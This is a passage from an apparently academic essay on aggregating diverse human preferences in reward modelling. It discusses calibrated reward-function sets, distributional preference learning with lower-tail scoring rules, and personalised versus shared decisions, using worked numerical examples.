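A small set of reward functions is enough, as random sampling shows. Suppose we draw $k$ annotators at random and give their reward functions equal weight. If a share $p$ of the population prefers the first response of a pair, the squared error in estimating $p$ is on average $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. With 25 functions, the average squared error is therefore at most 0.01. Halpern and colleagues prove the general result that the number of functions needed grows like one over the error allowed.

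A fitted set can have a low error and still not represent everybody. A random draw of 25 annotators has a 47% chance of missing a group with a 3% share. A draw of eight, the number of functions Halpern and colleagues used in their experiments, has a 78% chance of missing that group and a 43% chance of missing a group with a 10% share. A fitted set isn't a random draw, but including a small group does little to lower its error.

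Halpern and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated set of reward models in general, even for one prompt with the exact vote shares known. Their practical method adds one reward model at a time. It trains the first on the vote shares and each later one on the remaining error, then readjusts all the weights.

The experiments used four datasets with between 3.5 and 10 annotators or simulated annotators per pair, and started from Llama 3 8B. On held-out prompts, sets of two to four reward models had lower calibration error than any single ranking of the responses could achieve, and the gains levelled off at about six models. A single ranking is a weak baseline because it must put all its weight on one response in each pair. When annotators split 63:37, its squared error on that pair is at least 0.137, while an ordinary Bradley-Terry model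 that predicts 63% has no error. The sets describe disagreement better than one fixed ordering, but a comparison with the probabilities from a pooled reward model would have been more informative.

The developer trains a policy for each reward function, then shows users several answers, lets them pick a policy, or samples a policy in proportion to its weight. With sampling, a 10% group gets its favoured policy a tenth of the time. This treats groups in proportion to their size, unlike a worst-off rule, which ignores size. Only each function's ordering matters, so its zero point and scale have no effect, and there are no cluster assignments to get wrong.

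However, the reward functions may not match any annotator's preferences. As Halpern and colleagues note, infinitely many mixtures of preferences produce the same vote shares, so a developer who applied the maxmin rule to one calibrated set might protect preferences that no annotator holds. Careless answers cause a related problem, because the model assumes that annotators always choose according to their own reward. Suppose everyone prefers the better-written response but answers a fifth of the questions at random. The worse response then gets 10% of the votes on every pair, and functions with a total weight of 10% have to prefer it. A developer who samples from the set will therefore sometimes deploy a policy trained to favor bad writing.

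### Scoring responses by their lower tail

Another approach models the disagreement over each response. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell start from what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects annotators' judgements but that the reward model can't see, such as who is judging. Their reward model predicts a whole distribution of rewards for each response where an ordinary one predicts a single score. If the distributions are normal, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the simplest version gives

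$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The developer can use the spread to detect hidden context, and can train the policy to avoid responses that some people would score very low.

Comparisons can reveal the spread in how annotators value a response, even without annotator identifiers. Suppose response A takes a political side, and half of the annotators value the response at 3 while the other half value it at −3. Response B is neutral and worth 0 to everyone, and C is a clumsier version of B, worth −1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A and B split 50:50, B beats C 73% of the time, and A beats C only 55% of the time. A single score for each response can't fit all three figures. The normal model fits them by giving A the same mean as B and nearly seven times the spread, so a developer who compares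 responses by their lower tails will prefer B.

The same figures would appear if people answered carelessly whenever A was one of the options. If annotators have exactly opposite tastes on everything, all pairs split 50:50 and the data are consistent with any spread. *Distributional Preference Learning* leaves open when the method can recover the true distribution.

A tail rule scores a response by its lowest rewards across people. It needs neither the number of clusters $K$ nor cluster rewards, so unstable assignments and the clusters' separate zero points no longer matter, but the developer must choose a cut-off. Suppose a response is worth −3 to 5% of people and 0 to everyone else. A rule that uses the 10th percentile scores it 0, ignoring the minority, while a rule that averages the worst tenth of rewards scores it −1.5. Averaging with a cut-off of 100% gives the average rule, and as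 the cut-off shrinks, the score approaches the reward of the worst-off individual. Varying $K$ covers the same range, but the developer sets the cut-off openly and can state what share of people the rule ignores.

The tail rule keeps no record of who is in the tail. This matters if, for example, a population has three equal groups and each prompt has a bland response worth 1 to everyone and a livelier one worth 2 to two groups and 0 to the third, where the group that gets 0 rotates from prompt to prompt. A rule that maximizes the reward of the worst-off third on each prompt always picks the bland response, so every group averages 1, whereas the livelier responses would give every group an average of 1.33. The maxmin rule over clusters would choose the livelier responses because it averages each cluster's reward over prompts before taking the minimum. A developer who uses the tail rule gets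 more bland answers but doesn't have to identify which group anyone belongs to.

### Personal answers and shared decisions

In the 2026 paper on personalised preferences discussed earlier, Gârbacea argues that a developer could stop combining preferences, because every way of combining them leaves somebody out. Gârbacea draws an analogy to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no rule for combining rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. These conditions don't carry over exactly to reward models, but Gârbacea concludes that every pooled reward imposes some value judgement. If 60% of annotators want direct answers and 40% want caveats, training on the pooled data makes the model direct with everyone. A model that adapts to each user could give both groups what they want.

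Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% over non-personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised language tasks. But Chen and colleagues found that personal information gave almost no gain on PRISM. The benefit therefore depends heavily on the task and on how much the system knows about a person.

When only one person reads an answer, personalisation removes most of the problems with clusters. The system doesn't have to compromise between people, so it doesn't have to compare them, and neither the number of clusters $K$ nor the zero point of the rewards matters. Some people are still served worse than others, but they are now those with little data or with tastes that the shared functions don't cover, and no worst-off rule protects them.

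Some outputs affect many people at once. Freedman points to AI systems that moderate online communities, help people find consensus on contested public questions, and inform the allocation of donated organs, food and social services. A post stays up or comes down for the whole forum, however accurately the moderation model predicts each member's preferences. Personal reward models can supply the votes for such decisions, as in the jury method, but the system still needs a rule for combining them.

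Personalisation also depends on decisions made for everyone. Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", in which models adapt to users within safety constraints that apply to all, partly to limit filter bubbles and manipulation. People disagree about those constraints too, as the harm ratings in PluriHarms showed. Someone has to decide on them for all users, because they can't be set separately to suit each user's preferences.

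A new user also needs a default before the system knows anything about them. Personalisation makes the choice of default less important because users can change it. If switching takes effort equivalent to a loss of $c$, anyone who loses more than $c$ from the default can switch, so no informed user loses more than $c$. The worst-off rule then matters mainly for people who don't know that they can switch or can't describe what they want. A forum member who dislikes the moderation rule can avoid it only by leaving, so the developer still has to choose between an average, a vote and a worst-off rule.
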